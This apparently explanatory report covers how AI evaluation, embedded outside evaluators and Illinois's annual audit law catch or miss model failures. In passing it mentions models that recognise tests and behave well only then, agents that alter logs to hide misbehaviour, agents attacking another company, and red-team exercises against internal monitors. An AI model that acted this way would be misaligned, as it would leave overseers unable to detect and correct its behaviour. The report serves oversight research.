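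These numbers are invented, and the real overlap between the four methods is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of a model's problems. Researchers can partly measure it by testing the methods on models with planted behaviours. In AuditBench, Petri's summaries helped with one behaviour and plain chat helped with another, so those two methods complemented each other. But both use only the model's outputs, and the result may not hold for behaviours that nobody planted.

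Evaluation awareness is the most obvious reason several methods can miss the same problem. Benchmarks, red teaming and behavioural evaluations usually give the model artificial inputs, and a model that recognises these as tests can behave well in all three. Interpretability may reveal this recognition, but researchers who record activations only during tests still won't see what the model does elsewhere.

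If a red team, a behavioural evaluation and a monitor of real use all rely on the same judge model, they will all miss the kinds of failure it overlooks. Investigators increasingly depend on models too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside researchers who investigated had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

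Test designers can also all fail to anticipate the same problem. OpenAI checked its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in several ways, but none of them tested for flattery. Several methods may also rely on the same records, so an agent that alters its log will mislead everyone who uses that log. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that developers should protect the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security.

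For a second method, having different weaknesses from the first matters more than being accurate on its own. A method that misses half of all problems, independently of the first, leaves 15 of the 100 undetected, while the more accurate method with overlapping misses left 24. This favours replays of real conversations, judges from another company and testers who haven't seen the developer's list of threats.

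It also favours attacking the safeguards themselves. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities.

### Who can keep watching?

Developers can observe a system much more closely than outsiders who only have API access, but they have reasons to play down what they find. Outsiders can publish their findings without permission.

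Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for someone else, might combine a developer's access with an outsider's independence. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

An ordinary outside test is much more limited. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 that month using five tasks and 10 business days of API access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR looked at whether the model would speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

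Anthropic has since given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access for now. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

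Anthropic had first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

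METR had greater access in a separate project, for which it spent 11 weeks studying how far AI has sped up research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ten days of API access would hardly have given METR the evidence to question the company's judgement on this.

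Readers can't check much of that evidence, however. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk. That concern is reasonable, but a company with something to hide could also raise it, so METR's right to say which findings depend on redacted evidence matters a great deal.

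OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They divide the work partly by method, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests or internal use show models doing so, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
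- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

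This arrangement could reduce the number of problems that several evaluations all miss, particularly because Transluce will look for gaps in the tests. But it falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies in the same report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

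Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee who knows about an undocumented failure may have no way to get it into the report.

Neither company's arrangement yet gives outsiders a continuous view of ordinary use. Anthropic does not give METR access to customer data, and OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use. Embedded evaluators may therefore detect internal changes and failures over long tasks, while the public still depends on developers to find rare failures in customers' use. The companies have good privacy reasons for this. As a possible compromise, evaluators could check the monitoring software and its error rates without reading customers' conversations.

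### Annual audits in Illinois

Embedded evaluation is voluntary, but from 2028 Illinois will require annual independent audits of some AI developers' safety practices. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first law in the United States to mandate such audits.

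Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, including its duty to follow that framework. The auditor may see unredacted versions of all materials reasonably necessary for this, though the company can restrict copying and note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

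The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. If a company's framework promises monthly tests for deception, the auditor can check that the company ran them, but a company that promises no such tests may comply fully without anyone testing for deception. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A change that made a chatbot flatter its users would normally fall outside this definition.

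A yearly test would also miss most short-lived changes, as Metaxa and Engler argue. An auditor who reads a year of records can detect more of them, but only if the company kept the records. The Act does provide for more frequent reports on one subject, the catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their models. Every three months, by default, developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of these risks. These reports are exempt from public records requests.

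The audits could nevertheless cover whether a developer follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is close to what an Illinois auditor will have to check. As thezvi observes, none of OpenAI's four embedded assessors is checking this. The Act also has stricter rules on independence. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make payment depend on the result. The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify a firm.

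TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. He may be right about the supply of auditors, but without national standards, two competent firms could still disagree about whether a company's tests were adequate.

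### What an assessment should disclose

Without agreed standards, assessors can at least report what they did. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard summary to accompany any assessment. It would cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each item, the auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

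The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed such details, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (a comprehensive account). The average was 1.25 for what the auditors had evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and pay. Only three reports disclosed anything about selection or pay. The scores measure disclosure, not test quality, and they predate the 2026 arrangements. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, METR states the length and type of access, the lack of payment and Anthropic's right to edit.

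For detecting change, it is especially important that auditors state on the card whether and when they will repeat the evaluation, and what would make its results obsolete, such as further fine-tuning or a new component. For the travel company, the auditors might write that the results hold for one model version with the instructions of 1 June, and that the company must repeat the tests if it changes either. The Illinois Act requires auditors to disclose their methods, the information they reviewed and their conflicts of interest, but not which changes would make their findings out of date before the next annual audit.
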